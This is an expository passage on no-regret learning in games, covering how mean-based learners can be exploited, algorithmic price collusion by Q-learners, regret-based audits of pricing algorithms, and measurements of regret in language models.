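Suppose the follower always takes the action with the best total so far, and the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The follower chooses Left throughout the first half, which ends with totals of 50 for Left, 0 for Right and −500 for Middle. After 50 rounds of Bottom, Left loses its lead and the follower switches to Right. Middle is now the best response, but its total takes the remaining 450 rounds to catch up, so the follower keeps playing Right. The leader earns 2 in each of those rounds, or 900 in total.

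The follower's total payoff is 0, and no fixed action would have earned more, so its external regret is zero. Its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned 450 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right. The same trick works against any "mean-based" learner, which rarely plays actions whose total payoffs so far are well below the best. Hedge and the usual versions of Exp3 are mean-based.

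Mark Braverman and colleagues had discovered this weakness in auctions. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017), a seller gives the item away in early rounds, so certain bids build up a good record, and then overcharges for the same bids. A mean-based buyer keeps making them until its accumulated gains are gone. With a suitable set of bids, the seller can extract almost all of what the item is worth to the buyer. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several buyers.

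Low swap regret prevents this in ordinary two-player games. If the follower has low swap regret, Right was nearly a best response to the leader's mixture of actions in the rounds where the follower chose Right. The leader could therefore have announced that mixture and obtained Right anyway, so it earned at most about the Stackelberg value in those rounds. The same applies to each of the follower's other actions. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) concludes that the leader's best long-run plan is to play its Stackelberg strategy every round. Conversely, *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that if a learner does not have low swap regret, the leader can earn more than the Stackelberg value against it in some game.

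Low external regret is enough in zero-sum games and when the learner has only two actions. With two actions, the gain from swapping each for the other is the gain from always playing the first plus the gain from always playing the second. In the ten-round example at the start, each of those gains was 5, so the swap regret was 10.

The protection can take a long time to take effect. Hartline gives a game in which a follower with regret r lets the leader gain r/ε, where ε can be as small as we like. He adds that games with private information or several moves need stronger notions of regret than swap regret.

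### Do pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high?

Competing sellers face a version of the prisoner's dilemma, since each gains by undercutting the other but both do better if neither does. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested Q-learning in this setting in a 2020 simulation. Two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit, repeatedly choose among 15 prices. The competitive (Nash) price is about 1.47, and the price that maximises their joint profit is about 1.92. Each seller's state is the pair of prices from the previous round, so its table has 225 states and 3,375 entries. The discount factor is 0.95, and exploration fades over time.

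Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the most the sellers could earn together. With two sellers, average profits ended up between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning and exploration rates. They were 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When the experimenters forced one of two sellers to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds. This looks like punishment, although nobody programmed it and the sellers never communicated.

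These sellers have high external regret. In Calvano's market, a seller at the joint optimum earns about 0.34 a round. If it cut its price to 1.66 while its rival stayed at 1.92, it would earn 0.41. Q-learning is not a no-regret algorithm, so the high prices do not contradict the theorems about no-regret learning.

Researchers disagree about why the prices are high. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites a re-examination by Arnoud den Boer and colleagues, who found too little evidence that these Q-learners systematically learn collusive strategies. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin showed that poor exploration can produce similar prices. John Asker and colleagues tested Q-learners that do not remember past prices, and so cannot punish anyone. Prices were competitive when the sellers saw what every price would have earned, but high when they saw only the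 result of their own price. Learning also took hundreds of thousands of rounds in Calvano's simulation. However, there is some evidence from a real market. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that German petrol prices rose substantially where both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing algorithms.

### Auditing sellers by their regret

US courts generally require evidence of an agreement before they find sellers liable for collusion, and two separate Q-learners leave no such evidence. Hartline, Long and Zhang propose testing each seller's swap regret instead. The regulator needs a log of the seller's prices, its sales and the probabilities from which it drew each price. It uses importance weighting, as Exp3 does, to estimate what other prices would have earned. Since the regulator may not know the seller's cost, it uses whichever plausible cost makes the regret lowest. A seller can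 pass the test no matter what its rivals do, without revealing its source code.

The audit needs a lot of data. To pass sellers with regret up to r and fail those above 2r, the number of rounds must be of order

$$\Big(\frac{k\,\bar p}{\alpha\, r}\Big)^2\log\frac k\delta,$$

where k is the number of prices, $\bar p$ the highest price, α the smallest probability of trying any price, and δ the chance of error. With ten prices up to 1, α = 0.01 and r = δ = 0.05, this is about two billion rounds, before constants. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, remove the requirement to try every price by assuming the worst about untried ones, but still consider the method best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

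They also show why testing external regret would not be enough. In their example, both sellers have vanishing external regret, but one manipulates its mean-based rival so that both charge high prices in a constant fraction of rounds and earn more than at any correlated equilibrium. This could not happen if both had low swap regret, because their play would then be close to a correlated equilibrium.

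A regulator who doesn't know the sellers' costs can mistake a high price for a competitive one. In Calvano's market, 1.92 would be the competitive price if each unit cost 1.53 instead of 1, so a regulator who considered 1.53 plausible would pass both sellers. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same problem in simulations with Q-learners and concluded that regulators may have to investigate costs separately.

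*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection by showing that prices can stay high even if one seller has no swap regret and the other never reacts to it. For example, suppose production is free and buyers take the cheaper of two identical products if it costs at most 1. Each round, seller B picks a price of 1 or 0.45 at random, with equal probability. Seller A's best response is 0.99, which sells half the time and earns 0.495 a round, whereas undercutting 0.45 would earn at most 0.44. Seller B earns 0.225 a round, and buyers pay 0.72 on average, although competition would push the price close to 0. The paper also proves that such a pair of algorithms can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither seller would gain by switching to a different algorithm.

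This shows that auditing one seller is not enough. Hartline, Wang and Zhang reply that the regulator would catch the manipulating seller, and an audit of both sellers would do so here. Seller B's regret is about 0.75, because it could earn 0.98 a round by always charging 0.98 against A's price of 0.99.

### Regret in language models

Companies can also let language models set prices or bid, although nobody designed these models to have low regret. In 2024, Chanwoo Park and colleagues measured the regret of GPT-4 and other models in repeated decisions and games. In most of their tests, GPT-4's regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, but the runs were too short to establish a long-run rate. GPT-4 also did poorly on some simple sequences. When the better of two actions alternated from round to round, it tended to choose the action with the better record just as that action was about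 to do badly, which is also how fictitious play fails.

Bandit feedback is harder for these models because they must explore. In 2024, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that only one of the setups they tried explored reliably. It used GPT-4 with a prompt that summarised past results and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The same year, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that GPT-4 sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

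Training can reduce a model's regret. Park and colleagues proposed a training loss based on regret, and proved that a very simple attention model trained with it implements a known no-regret algorithm from the same family as Hedge. In November 2025, Park and other colleagues had models generate many sequences of decisions, then fine-tuned the models on the sequences with the lowest regret. This improved the decisions of several models, including GPT-4o mini. Current models are far more capable than any of these, so the measurements are weak evidence of how much regret today's agents have. Lower external regret would not necessarily make them better players, because an agent that learned to behave like Hedge would defect against tit-for-tat and could be exploited in the same way as Hedge.
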